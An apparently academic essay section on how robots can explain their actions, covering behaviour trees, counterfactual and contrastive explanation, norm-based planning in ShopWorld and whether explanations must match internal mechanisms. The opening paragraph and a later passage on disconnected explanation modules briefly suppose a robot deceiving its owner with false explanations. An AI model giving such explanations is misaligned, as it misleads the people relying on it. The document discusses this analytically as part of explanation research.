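Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that the robot already has the listener's model, in the same format as its own. They point out that a robot could deceive people if its corrections didn't have to agree with its own model. It might falsely say that moving requires a warm battery. If this made the plan look optimal, the listener would be as satisfied as with a true correction, so her satisfaction isn't evidence that the explanation is true.

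### Behaviour trees

Many robots follow a behaviour tree written by their programmers rather than working out a plan from preconditions and effects. The tree specifies what to do and what to try if that fails. At the tips of the tree, action nodes run code and condition nodes check facts. The nodes above them control the order. A sequence node runs its children one after another and fails if any of them fails. A fallback node tries its children in turn until one succeeds. Each node reports whether it is running, has succeeded or has failed.

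*Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees* (Han, Giger and colleagues, 2021) adds labels to such trees so that a robot can explain itself. In its example, a robot collects screws, gears and other parts for a gearbox. The top of the tree is the goal, building a gearbox kit. Below it are subgoals such as picking up a screw, then steps such as detecting the screw, and finally individual actions.

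A program answers "What are you doing?" by naming the node that is running, and "Why?" by climbing the tree to the nearest node with a different name. While looking at the chuck, the part of a machine that will hold the large gear, the robot can therefore say that it is looking there to detect the chuck. To explain a failure, the program looks for a fallback node whose first option failed, then searches below it for the action responsible. If the camera failed to find the chuck, the program answers that the robot could not insert the large gear because looking at the chuck failed.

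The owner's questions about what happens if a step fails can be answered from the tree, which includes the alternatives and the number of times the robot will retry. A list of next steps covers only the case where everything works.

But the answer to "Why?" can contain only what someone put in the tree. Han and colleagues also tried their method on a simulated taxi, whose route came from a learned policy that avoids tolls. The taxi takes a detour because one toll carries a larger penalty than three extra moves. Asked why it is moving right, it answers that it is doing so to navigate to the passenger. That would be equally true on the shorter route, and the answer can't mention the toll because the tree has no node for it. At the end of the trip, the taxi gives a circular explanation, that it is dropping off the passenger in order to go and drop off the passenger. Han and colleagues suggest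 displaying the taxi's tree beside one for the route a person expected, which at least shows where the two differ. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of the field, ranks both these trees and Lindner and Olz's links below methods that can work out what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

### Plans as resources for action

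All these methods assume that a robot's plan, or something like one, accounts for what it does. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985), an anthropologist who studied how people used a photocopier with a computerised help system, rejects this assumption for people. She argues that people use plans as one resource among others when they think about what to do, and that plans neither determine their actions nor adequately reconstruct them afterwards.

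The study opens by comparing two kinds of navigator. A European navigator charts a course in advance and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an island and responds to the wind, waves and stars along the way. He can point to his destination at any moment, but he can't describe his course. So he could explain his purpose but would have no plan to explain.

Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it. Saying that someone acted according to a plan only repeats that the action was purposeful, and doesn't explain how the person fitted each movement to the circumstances. People can always describe an action afterwards as if it had followed a rational plan, so even a convincing description of this kind is weak evidence that there was a plan.

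Agre and Chapman (1988), in *What are plans for?*, apply the argument to machines. They contrast plans that a machine executes like a program with plans that work like directions from another person. Agre gave three people a one-sentence set of directions from his flat to the subway. The directions didn't mention a fence they had to walk around, a car park that looked like a turning, or the lack of a sign near a street named in the directions. All three arrived without difficulty because they could work out what the directions meant along the way.

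Agre and Chapman also built Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. In one situation, no cube is in line with the bee. The penguin has to walk to a cube, kick it so that it stops against another, walk round it and kick it at the bee. A conventional planner would produce these four steps in advance. Pengi may take the same steps without a plan, by choosing each action from what it sees at that moment. It makes the final kick because the cube is now in line with the bee, whereas a plan-following program makes it because it has reached step four.

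"To kill the bee" may be a good explanation of both kicks, but "because it was the next step in my plan" is false of Pengi. The difference matters when the situation changes. If another bee wandered into line with a nearer cube after the third step, Pengi could kick that cube instead, while a program that only followed its plan would miss the opportunity unless someone had programmed it to check for one.

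The objection has little force against a robot that takes each step from a stored plan. If engineers deleted the trip to the pantry from that plan, the robot would stop going there, so the plan determines which steps it takes. The plan may not determine how the robot moves its arm during a step. Suchman's evidence is about people, and it doesn't show that engineers can't build such a robot.

It applies much better to robots that keep deciding what to do next, such as the household robot whose planner chooses again every five seconds. Someone could record five of its subtasks and correctly work out the causal links between them, even if the robot had never represented the five together. The claim that it fetched the can "in order to" refill the fridge would then need support from whatever made it choose to fetch the can. Behaviour trees fall between the two cases. The programmer fixes the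 options in advance, but the robot's conditions and failures determine which ones it takes, so a truthful account of its next steps has to include "unless" clauses.

Agre and Chapman's directions also raise a difficulty for model reconciliation, because a robot that explains its plan by correcting the listener's model needs a written version of that model. The directions worked because the speaker and the walkers shared a great deal of knowledge, and Agre and Chapman doubt anyone could list it all. Suchman describes an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to write down everything the speakers in a short conversation had understood. The more precise he asked them to be, the more they had to add, and they gave up.

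This may not matter for a narrow task, since the robot needs only the few beliefs that affect the plan, such as whether Fetch must tuck in its arm. But suppose the coke robot's shortest route runs through a bedroom where a guest is asleep. If the robot's model of the owner doesn't include her belief that nobody should disturb the guest, the plan will look optimal in that model. The robot will find nothing to explain, and the owner will wonder why it went that way.

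## What does a counterfactual answer add?

If an owner hears that the robot would have looked in the opposite corner had she put the ball there, she learns about a trip it never made. She couldn't learn this from the causal links in its actual plan, which connect only the steps in that plan. On Woodward's account, a good explanation has to support answers of this kind. But how much she learns about the robot's purpose depends on which circumstance the answer changes.

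### What the answer changes

A counterfactual answer can change the world, the robot's information, its abilities, the constraints on it, or its goal.

| What changes | Example | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| The world | "If the ball had been in the opposite corner, I would have gone there." | The route depends on where the ball is |
| The robot's information | "If I had not seen you move the ball, I would have gone to its old place." | A trip to the wrong corner may come from a false belief, not a different goal |
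| Its abilities | "If my gripper had worked, I would have picked up the ball instead of calling you." | Calling her was another means of getting the ball |
| Its constraints | "If you let me into the bedroom, I would have taken the shorter way." | The detour comes from a rule, not from the search |
| Its goal | "If you had asked for the cup, I would have gone to the table." | The trip to the corner depended on her request for the ball |

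Moving the ball doesn't rule out some other purposes, such as going to anything red. Changing the goal is a more direct test because everything else in the room stays the same. If the robot would still have gone to the corner had she asked for the cup, her request for the ball doesn't explain the trip. Some of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested behaved this way in the study's own scenes.

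Counterfactual explanations of systems trained by reinforcement learning have mostly changed only what the system perceives. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue that this is enough only for simple tasks, such as a deterministic game whose goal everyone knows. They imagine a passenger in a driverless taxi that takes a longer route than she expects. It would be little help to tell her which changes to the camera image would have made the taxi turn. She needs to know that it is on its way to collect someone else, and that it would have taken the shorter route if its current goal had been to deliver her. They also call for explanations that vary the balance between objectives such as speed and safety, unexpected events such as a blocked road, and the social rules the system follows.

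Suppose the household robot turns left and reports that it would have turned right if one patch of its camera image had been less red. This may be true, and it could help an engineer find a fault. But it doesn't tell us the robot's purpose, because a robot looking for the ball, one that goes to anything red, and one that follows a fixed rule about pixels could all give the same answer. We learn more from sensor readings by varying them separately from the things they normally indicate, as in the laser robot's room with the hologram.

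An automated planning task lists the goal separately from the starting situation and the available actions, so the goal is easy to change. Yet in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, a survey of the field, Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026) found much more work on changing the starting situation or the actions, often to make an unsolvable task solvable. Some systems generate and revise their own goals, but they rarely compare several alternatives.

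Another way to find out what an action is for is to suppose that its result would have happened anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner used this idea in a 2018 definition of intention, which *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) sets out and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts to situations with several agents. Roughly, an agent intends a result of its action if another available action would have been at least as good for the agent if that result had been guaranteed. The result must also be the best for the agent among those the action can produce.

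For example, suppose the robot gains 10 points if the ball ends up in the basket and loses 1 for making the trip. Fetching the ball scores 9, and staying in the dock scores 0. If the ball were going to end up in the basket anyway, staying would score 10 and making the trip only 9, so the robot would stay. It therefore makes the trip in order to get the ball into the basket. Its wheels also flatten the rug on the way. If the rug were going to end up flat anyway, fetching the ball would still score 9 and staying 0, so the robot would still go, which means flattening the rug is a side effect.

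The robot's beliefs matter here too. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under a definition of this type, agents do not intentionally cause outcomes they believe they can't influence. The test therefore requires knowledge of the robot's beliefs and values, which an observer may not have.

### Lipton's difference condition

Suppose the owner asks why the robot searched the corner rather than under the sofa. Contrastive questions like this also concern something that did not happen, but their answers don't have to describe a hypothetical situation. *Contrastive Explanation* adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's standard for a good answer, which he called the difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the history ...".

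The owner's instruction to find the ball helped cause the robot to search the corner. But the instruction doesn't satisfy the condition, because the robot had the same instruction when it didn't search under the sofa. A better answer is that the robot saw the ball roll into the corner and saw nothing roll under the sofa.

David Lewis had proposed a slightly different rule, which is to cite an event in the causal history of P that would not have been in the causal history of Q if Q had occurred. The two rules disagree if the robot saw one ball roll into the corner and another roll under the sofa, then searched the corner. Lewis's rule accepts the sighting of the ball in the corner as an answer, because that sighting would not have been among the causes of a search under the sofa. Lipton's rule rejects it because there was a corresponding sighting at the sofa. Lipton's rule works better here,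 since the owner wants to know why the robot chose one place over the other. The reason might be that the corner was nearer.

Researchers don't use the term "counterfactual" consistently. Miller calls "why this rather than that?" a counterfactual question because the "that", or foil, is hypothetical, while Marfil and colleagues treat it as the usual way to ask for a counterfactual explanation. Miller also complains that most programs for answering why-not questions don't explicitly use the difference between what happened and the foil.

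A counterfactual can help to answer a contrastive question. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that took road A rather than another route. If the other route would have taken longer, the explanation is that the vehicle took road A to save time. This holds only if the vehicle's route-finding took time into account. A choice can have advantages that were not reasons for it, and road A may also have been smoother or quieter than the alternatives.

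### Two rules in ShopWorld

In ShopWorld, the simulated shop that Arnold and colleagues use, the robot judges alternatives by the same rules it used to choose its actions. Its owner has sent it there with enough money to buy either a pair of glasses or a watch, but not both. It can pick up, put down or buy an object, or leave the shop.

Its two rules are written in a temporal logic, which has symbols for when something is true. F means "at some time, now or later", and G means "now and at all later times". The other symbols are ∀x for "for every object x", ∧ for "and", and ¬ for "not".

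1. ∀x. F(holding(x) ∧ leftStore)
2. ∀x. G¬(holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore)

Rule 1 sets the robot's errand, which is to be outside the shop holding each object at some time. Rule 2 forbids shoplifting, so the robot should never be outside the shop holding an object it has not bought. The planner counts the objects for which each rule is broken, so leaving with one object is better than leaving with none.

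Each rule also has a priority and a weight. If two rules have the same priority, the robot can trade one off against the other. It prefers k₁ violations of a rule with weight w₁ to k₂ violations of a rule with weight w₂ if k₁w₁ < k₂w₂. But it never breaks a rule of higher priority to satisfy one of lower priority. The errand has priority 0 and the ban on shoplifting has priority 1, so the robot would not steal one object even to complete an errand for a thousand other objects.

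| Course of action | Objects stolen | Objects left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy the watch, steal the glasses and leave | 1 | 0 |
| Steal both and leave | 2 | 0 |

The planner compares plans by their thefts first, and considers the objects left behind only to break a tie. Buying either object and leaving the other is therefore best, and the robot happens to buy the glasses. If both rules had the same priority and a weight of 1, this plan would have a penalty of 1, but so would buying the watch and stealing the glasses. The robot would then have no reason to prefer the plan without theft.

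When someone asks why some description of the robot's behaviour is true, a program goes through three cases:

1. If the description is false, the robot corrects it. Asked why it didn't buy anything, it replies, "I bought the glasses."
2. If the description would have been true whatever the robot did, it replies that the alternative was impossible. This is its answer when someone asks why it didn't buy everything.
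3. Otherwise, the program finds the best course of action that would have made the description false, judged by the robot's own rules, and compares it with what the robot did.

The third case applies when the owner asks why the robot did not leave the shop holding everything. The robot answers that it could have done so, but only by breaking more important rules. If she asks how, it describes picking up both objects, buying the watch and leaving. If she asks why that would have been worse, it replies that leaving with glasses it had not paid for is worse than leaving without the watch.

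The program compares what the robot did with the best alternative. Stealing both objects would also have got everything out of the shop, but the robot's choice would have looked even better in comparison.

Sometimes a counterfactual answer shows that the robot's best alternative was just as good as what it did. *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) includes the question "Why did you buy the glasses?" The robot answers that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and if asked how, it describes buying the watch. The owner learns that the robot had no preference for the glasses. If the robot had said that she needed glasses more than a watch, its answer might have sounded better, but the robot would have been inventing a purpose.

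The program's answer in the second case is less helpful. The program can report that buying everything was impossible, but it can't determine why. The owner has to work out for herself that the robot would have bought both objects if she had given it more money.

### Supposing a different task

The owner can also ask what the robot would have done under different rules. A companion paper, *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), shows how this works. The user says, "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything", and the planner makes a new plan without that errand. The robot then mentions only the ban on shoplifting when the user asks which rules it would follow. When the user asks what it would have done, it answers, "I would have left the store", and adds that this would not have broken any rules. The user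 replies, "Make it so", and the robot permanently removes the errand from its rules.

If the user gives a direct order, such as "You must not leave the store", the robot adds the rule and checks its past behaviour against it, but doesn't work out what it would have done instead. It reports that it has now broken two rules, by leaving without the watch and by leaving at all. The planner produces a new course of action only when the user says "suppose" or a similar phrase.

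The rules also imply that if the owner suspended the ban on shoplifting but kept the errand, the robot would leave with both objects. Comparing the three tasks shows that the errand gives the robot its reason to take anything, while the ban gives it a reason to pay and so limits it to the one object it can afford. "I bought the glasses to complete my errand" is therefore an incomplete explanation, because the errand alone would have led to a theft. Such comparisons let an explanation place one task among others, as Arnold and colleagues want, and give the owner some idea of what to expect on another errand with the same ban.

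Even here, a counterfactual answer can suggest a purpose that the robot doesn't have. Without the errand, the robot could leave the store, stay among the shelves or buy the watch without breaking any rules, and the planner has picked one of several equally good courses. But "I would have left the store" sounds as if the robot would have had a reason to leave, and the owner learns otherwise only if she asks a further question.

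These answers depend on strong assumptions. Every action in ShopWorld has one certain result, which the robot knows in advance, and the robot can observe everything relevant. In an uncertain world, a different choice could lead to many outcomes, and the robot would have to explain bad luck as well as bad choices. Kasenberg and colleagues also assume that the robot always follows its rules as well as possible. The program therefore doesn't allow for the possibility that the alternative might have been better, and the robot can't report a mistake in its planning.

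Users must phrase their questions to the robot in fixed ways and name a rule exactly to remove it. A new rule automatically takes priority over the old ones. The robot doesn't keep track of what the user knows and gives explanations only when asked. The system also doesn't restrict who can change the rules, and Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that some moral rules should perhaps be impossible to remove.

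### Changing beliefs, circumstances and plans

A navigation method from 2021, designed for robots that have incomplete knowledge of a building, explains a robot's choice by finding the smallest change to its learned model that would have reversed it. In one illustration, a robot looking for a place about 100 metres away in an unfamiliar university building enters a classroom instead of following the hallway. Asked why, it answers that it would have followed the hallway if it had believed the classroom was 10 per cent likely to lead to the goal, instead of 90 per cent, and the hallway 95 per cent likely, instead of 75 per cent. The goal is the same in both cases, so the answer points to a bad estimate rather than an interest in classrooms. But the robot may perform best with deliberately inflated estimates, which could mislead someone who takes them as its actual beliefs.

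A more recent method changes the circumstances that a behaviour tree responds to. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) gives the example of a robot that gives someone sequences of items to remember. The person makes a mistake, and the robot ends the exercise instead of repeating the sequence. When a carer asks why, the answer is that the person's frustration was 0.8, and the robot would have repeated the sequence if it had been 0.7 or below.

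To find such answers, a program reconstructs the situation from the robot's log. It then changes one variable at a time in a causal model of the tree and its surroundings, and keeps every change that produces the foil. If no single change works, it tries pairs, then larger combinations, up to a limit. Love and colleagues tested the program on randomly generated trees by changing one starting condition and asking about the first difference in behaviour. The change altered the behaviour in 706 of 1,800 comparisons, and the program's explanations included the changed condition in all 706.

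This is good evidence that the method finds causes when its causal model is correct, though a missing connection in the model can hide a cause. The method is weaker at explaining purpose. The carer learns where the threshold is, but not whether the robot stops to spare the person distress or to avoid wasting time. The programmer may have had one of these purposes in mind, but a tree that contains only the threshold doesn't show which.

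In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) change the planning problem itself. In their example, a driver has to deliver meat and coffee, but the truck is at the depot and the driver is at the coffee shop, with no way to walk between them. No plan exists, so an explanation can't compare one plan with another. Their method looks for the fewest changes to the problem that would allow a plan with the properties the user wants. Here, starting the driver at the depot is enough. In ShopWorld, the owner could learn from a method like this that the robot needed more money.

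The method can also change the goal. If the user wants every possible plan to end with the truck back at the depot, one solution is to add this to the goal. The user then learns that the original goal did not require the truck to return, even if it did so in a particular plan.

Some counterfactual answers describe a different result without saying what the robot would have chosen. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) defines an explanation as the nearest sequence of actions that would have reversed the outcome. In one example, a robot picks up and drops an object that isn't fragile, and the object doesn't break. The explanation is a sequence in which the robot first cools the object rapidly, making it brittle, and then drops it. This explains why the object survived, but it doesn't show that the robot was trying to keep it intact. For that, we would need to know whether the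 robot would have put the object down more gently if it had been fragile.

Belle also covers cases where the robot lacked information. Suppose it drops an object without knowing that it is glass, and so doesn't know that it is now broken. The explanation can be either the missing fact or an extra step in which the robot checks the material. Both help distinguish ignorance from indifference, since a robot that unknowingly breaks a glass may still have the goal of keeping glasses whole.

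*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) addresses purpose more directly. It uses alternative courses of behaviour to explain the reward function that a system has learned, not the policy that determines its actions.

### Which alternatives are relevant?

A question can have far more counterfactual answers than anyone would want to hear. In Love and colleagues' tests, the program found 27 explanations for one question, all with the same number of changes. The average was only about three, but the test problems used at most 12 variables to describe the situation, and a real home has many more.

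Philosophers have mostly answered that the question determines which alternatives matter. In Alan Garfinkel's example, retold by Miller, a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he reportedly replied, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robbed banks and not other places, but not why he was a robber. ShopWorld's robot can make the same mistake. If the owner asks "Why did you buy the glasses?" because she had hoped the robot would save her money, an answer about the watch doesn't help her. The program chose the watch for comparison because buying it was the best alternative under the robot's rules, which give no value to unspent money.

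When the question doesn't name an alternative, people often compare what happened with what is normal. The philosopher Germund Hesslow considers a barn that catches fire after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. Oxygen is also a cause, but other barns contain oxygen and don't burn, so the cigarette is the better explanation. If a robot drops one greasy plate after carrying forty clean ones, the grease explains the accident better than gravity does. This approach requires someone to decide which cases are normal. An owner might compare the night of the accident with other nights, while an engineer might compare the robot with others of the same model.

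Programs usually choose the smallest change, so they need a way to measure size. Belle considers two measures, the difference in the number of actions and the difference in the number of properties those actions affect. The second measure alone would allow irrelevant steps, such as picking up and dropping another glass object, so Belle combines the two. He adds that the right measure may depend on the application. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that two situations can look almost identical but be many steps apart, and that changing a robot's goal may be much harder for a user than changing one feature of the room. They also want programs to leave out changes that the environment's rules make impossible.

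In Gigante and colleagues' method, the user or designer must therefore specify, before the program starts, which changes to the problem are allowed. If the list doesn't include changes to the goal, the explanation will never mention them, even when the goal puzzled the user. The approach in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) gives the user more control by letting her add constraints and ask again if the first explanation doesn't satisfy her. ShopWorld's follow-up questions serve a similar purpose, but both approaches work only if she knows what to ask.

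The smallest change is also not always the most informative about purpose. Suppose the household robot's battery is at 15 per cent and it returns to its dock below that level. The robot could tell its owner, "If my battery had been one per cent lower, I would have gone to my dock." That change is tiny, but it doesn't explain why the robot searched the corner. Moving the ball across the room is a much larger change but a better test of the robot's purpose. If the owner suspects that the robot goes to anything red, she needs to know what it would do about a red cushion. A program that looks only for the smallest change may never mention the cushion unless she can tell it what she suspects.

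## Must the explanation correspond to what happens inside the robot?

The robot in ShopWorld answers what-if questions with the same planner that chose its actions. Another program could learn to imitate those answers from thousands of examples without any connection to the planner. Its answers might be right just as often, but Arnold and colleagues would not accept them as explanations. They require an explanation to match how the robot arrives at its action when it acts, so an interpretation that someone constructs afterwards is not enough. Whether this requirement is reasonable depends on why people need the match and what counts as one.

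### The argument for a mapping

Arnold and colleagues don't set out a formal argument, but they observe that explaining an ongoing action carries implicit commitments about what the robot will do next. An argument for their requirement could run as follows:

1. People use explanations to decide what to expect from a robot in situations where they have not yet seen it.
2. The robot's internal operation produces its behaviour in those situations.
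3. An explanation that doesn't track this operation can be right about those situations only by luck.

An explanation that people can rely on must therefore track the robot's internal operation.

Most people who question a robot want to know what to expect. An owner who hears that the robot is looking for the ball may open a door for it or pick the ball up herself. An insurer, however, may want to know only what caused last week's accident. The insurer also needs the explanation to correspond to what happened inside the robot, but for a different reason. An account of the accident that names the wrong cause is false, whatever the robot does next.

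It is also hard to deny that a robot's internal operation, together with the floor, the battery and the people in its way, produces its behaviour. This supports only a limited conclusion, because different internal operations can produce the same behaviour, as in the two vacuum robots with identical routes.

The claim about luck is too strong. A tester who has run a robot in thousands of homes, varying the dirt and watching the robot follow it, can explain that it goes wherever the most dirt is. If she is right about the next home, that isn't luck, even if she doesn't know how the robot works. Her evidence is weaker for conditions she has never varied. For example, tests in familiar scenes would hardly have revealed the importance of the connection that Zhang and colleagues blocked. A more defensible premise is that past behaviour alone gives people little reason to trust an explanation in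 situations that differ from the tested ones in ways nobody has tested.

Research on language models provides some evidence for this weaker premise. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answers would be correct. In one of their five tasks, the model judged whether an item's price lay between two bounds. The familiar questions used dollar signs, and some of the unfamiliar ones used lira signs, which should not affect the comparison. The most successful method used an internal state that earlier research had linked to how the model solves the task. It copied this state from the run on a new question into runs on familiar questions, then checked whether the model gave the same answer it had given to the new question. If so, the answer to the new question had probably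 come from the usual mechanism.

On familiar questions, methods of this kind did about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better. On unfamiliar questions they did much better than earlier methods, and the best one raised the average score by 13.84 per cent. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Some of the earlier methods also used the model's internal states, but didn't check whether those states caused the answers. So finding the states that produced the behaviour helped more than merely looking inside. The models in this study answered questions in text, and the researchers predicted errors, not purposes, so the results support the premise about robots only by analogy.

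### Explaining people without looking into their brains

People explain one another's actions every day without knowing anything about neurons. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) uses this to defend explanations that treat an opaque neural network as a rational agent, as Dennett's intentional stance does. He discusses networks that make or support official decisions, such as whether a prisoner is likely to reoffend, and wants explanations that let people judge whether a decision was justified. Both the brain and a large network are too complex for anyone to follow step by step. He argues that if beliefs and desires are good enough to explain a judge's sentence, we should presume that they are good enough for a machine in the judge's place.

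He gives the example of a council that bans tall buildings. Residents would learn far more from hearing that the council wants to protect the area's recreational facilities and believes the ban will do so than from seeing published scans of its members' brains taken in the days before the vote.

Zerilli also argues that such explanations are adequate in their own right if they are brief and predict accurately. People can understand a brief explanation, and accurate predictions help to verify it because they suggest that the same factors would lead to the same result again. Such an explanation can be highly idealised and doesn't have to represent the system's inner states faithfully. He agrees that prediction alone is not enough, since someone could simulate an agent, predict all its responses and still not understand why it acted. He therefore also requires an explanation to be short and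 meaningful, but he doesn't require it to match the mechanism.

A short online text, *A note on judging explanations*, applies a similar view to robots. Suppose an observer explains a robot's behaviour by an algorithm and then discovers that the robot runs a different one. According to the note, this discovery doesn't make the explanation worse. If the observer's algorithm is simpler and has the same effects, it is a better explanation than the robot's actual algorithm, because it predicts the robot's behaviour with less work.

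A practical argument supports the same conclusion. Treating a complicated robot as if it had intentions may be the only workable way for ordinary users to understand it. If so, designers could reasonably make its behaviour look intentional, as long as users know beforehand what kind of machine it is.

### Replies to the case against mapping

The comparison with people supports a weaker conclusion than Zerilli draws. Suppose a man says he left a party because he was tired, when he really left to avoid his former boss. His explanation is false, even if he is tired at every party the boss attends and the explanation predicts each early departure. His friends know nothing about his neurons, but they took him to mean that tiredness made him leave. People therefore expect explanations to correspond to something in the person, at the level of reasons rather than neurons.

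Zerilli considers a parole officer who secretly stands to gain from a prisoner's release. He says the officer's decisions will remain obscure until the real motive is known. He thinks hidden motives aren't a problem for the networks he discusses, because they are too simple to have deceptive ones. That may be true of a network that only sorts prisoners into risk groups. But one part of a robot may produce its explanations while another produces its movements. If nothing connects the two parts, the robot can give a false explanation without any motive to deceive.

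Another of Zerilli's examples shows how an explanation can predict well and still name the wrong factor. A network scores prisoners by age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in its data, but doesn't use race itself. Zerilli says an explanation citing race would be "in some measure misleading", but valuable if it predicted the scores. It could alert people to an injustice. But a prisoner who wants to challenge a score needs to know that it would change if a mistaken conviction on the record were corrected, but not if the recorded race were.

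The same kind of mistake could be dangerous with a robot. Suppose a hospital robot keeps its distance from anything shorter than 1.5 metres, and the nurses explain that it is careful around children. The nurses will predict its behaviour well on a ward where every child is short and there are few other low objects. But they will wrongly expect it to keep its distance from a twelve-year-old who is taller than 1.5 metres.

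The online note depends on what "the same effects" means. If the simpler algorithm has the same effects only in the situations people have observed, the note gives them no reason to trust it elsewhere. If it has the same effects in every situation, it will never mislead anyone about the robot's surroundings, but it may still mislead an engineer who wants to repair or change the robot. Zerilli accepts that people need deeper explanations for such purposes, including preventing malfunctions and improving performance.

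Part of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* distinguishes a realist sense, in which the things an explanation mentions must exist, from an epistemic sense, in which they only need to help organise experience. The online note uses the epistemic sense, while Arnold and colleagues use the realist one. Agreeing on a sense would not settle the dispute, because the nurses' mistake about the robot has practical consequences either way.

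Telling users that a robot is a machine doesn't remove the problem either. An owner may know this and still believe, because of how her robot moves and talks, that it came into the kitchen to check on her. She can't learn from the warning which of the robot's apparent intentions correspond to anything that guides its behaviour.

### A robot that looks everything up

A defender of prediction could set a higher standard than the nurses meet, and ask for an explanation that is right about the robot's behaviour in every possible situation. We can examine this standard using a thought experiment from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argues that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and yet only one of them be intelligent, because they process information differently. His example is a machine that can pass for a person in an hour of typed conversation.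 Its makers consider every possible conversation of that length and store those in which the machine's side sounds sensible. The machine then looks for a stored conversation that starts like the present one and types the next line.

An ordinary planning robot stores a goal, keeps a map and works out routes. Suppose engineers simulated it through every possible hour of camera images and spoken requests, and recorded its next movement after each possible sequence. Suppose they then built a table robot, which has no planner and looks up each movement in those records. For that hour, it would do exactly what the planning robot would do, wherever people put the ball and whatever they asked for. Nobody could build it in practice, because the table would need more than 10⁶⁰ entries even if the camera could distinguish only ten scenes and the robot moved only once a minute.

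The same counterfactuals about the surroundings are therefore true of both robots. Each would have gone to the opposite corner if the ball had been there, and each would have gone to the cup if the owner had asked for it. But they respond differently to internal changes. If an engineer changes the planning robot's stored goal from "ball" to "cup" mid-trip, the robot will work out a route to the cup that avoids any chairs. The table robot has no single item she could change to get this result, so she would have to rewrite every entry that might come up in the rest of the hour.

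Faults also affect the two robots differently. If an error moves the ball on the planning robot's map, the robot will make a series of movements towards the wrong place. An error in one entry of the table causes one strange movement, and only after one particular sequence of images and requests.

The difference may not matter during that hour to an owner who never changes either robot internally. But "it is looking for the ball" misdescribes the table robot if it means that a goal inside the robot is controlling its movements now. The ball does help explain how the table came about. The table's entries lead the robot to the ball because the engineers copied them from a robot that was looking for it.

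Salmon argued more generally, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a being who knew all the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe could predict everything and still lack scientific understanding, because it could not tell whether one event caused another or merely came before it. For example, when a searchlight sweeps across the sky, the beam's earlier position doesn't cause its later one, since the turning of the lamp causes both. Salmon's claim is less convincing if the being can also predict what would happen under every intervention, including blocking the beam or turning the lamp by hand. The table robot is a clearer case, because we can identify exactly which interventions are missing from a complete list of its responses to surroundings and requests.

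A requirement about internal operation could be too narrow if it excluded every mechanism unlike our own. Block tries to avoid this with the example of Martians who behave just as humans do, trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds turn out to work differently. He writes that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they aren't intelligent. Similarly, one robot may plan forwards from where it stands and another backwards from the ball, but both are looking for the ball if an internal goal directs their planning.

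### Four grades of mapping

These cases suggest that mappings between an explanation and a robot can come in grades, each more demanding than the one above it in the table.

| Grade | What must agree with the explanation | An explanation that reaches this grade but no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Matching behaviour | What the robot has done so far | "It destroys blue objects", for the laser robot in ordinary rooms |
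| Matching behaviour under changed inputs | What the robot would do in other surroundings or after other requests | "It is looking for the ball", for the table robot |
| Causal abstraction | What the robot would do if someone changed the internal state that stands for its goal | "It is looking for the ball", for a network in which a pattern of activity spread over many units sets the target |
| Explicit stored goal | A goal that engineers can read in the robot's program and that its planner uses | "I must not shoplift", for the ShopWorld robot |

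Arnold and colleagues favour stored goals. They write the ShopWorld robot's rules in logic partly so that people can read, inspect and correct them directly, which is much harder to do with a reward function or a learned network. But an explanation can map onto the robot's internal operation, as they require, without the robot having a goal that anyone can read. Matching behaviour under changed inputs doesn't seem to be enough, since the table robot does that with no internal goal. The least demanding grade that meets their requirement is causal abstraction.

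The planner also has to use the stored goal. If the goal is in a file that nothing else reads, an explanation that cites that goal fails the test for causal abstraction, so it doesn't reach the highest grade either.

### Causal abstraction in a robot with two goals

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define this kind of correspondence precisely. They treat both the detailed system and the simpler account of it as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables together with rules that compute the value of each from the values of others. Let L be the detailed model of the robot and H the explanation. The function τ translates states of L into states of H, and ω translates changes that someone could make to L into changes to H. Write Run(L, i) for the state that L reaches after change i. The two models correspond if, for every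 change i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

In other words, we get the same result whether we change the robot and describe what happens in the explanation's terms, or make the corresponding change in the explanation and work out what follows. In the simplest version, each variable in the explanation corresponds to its own group of variables in the robot, and we ignore the robot's remaining variables.

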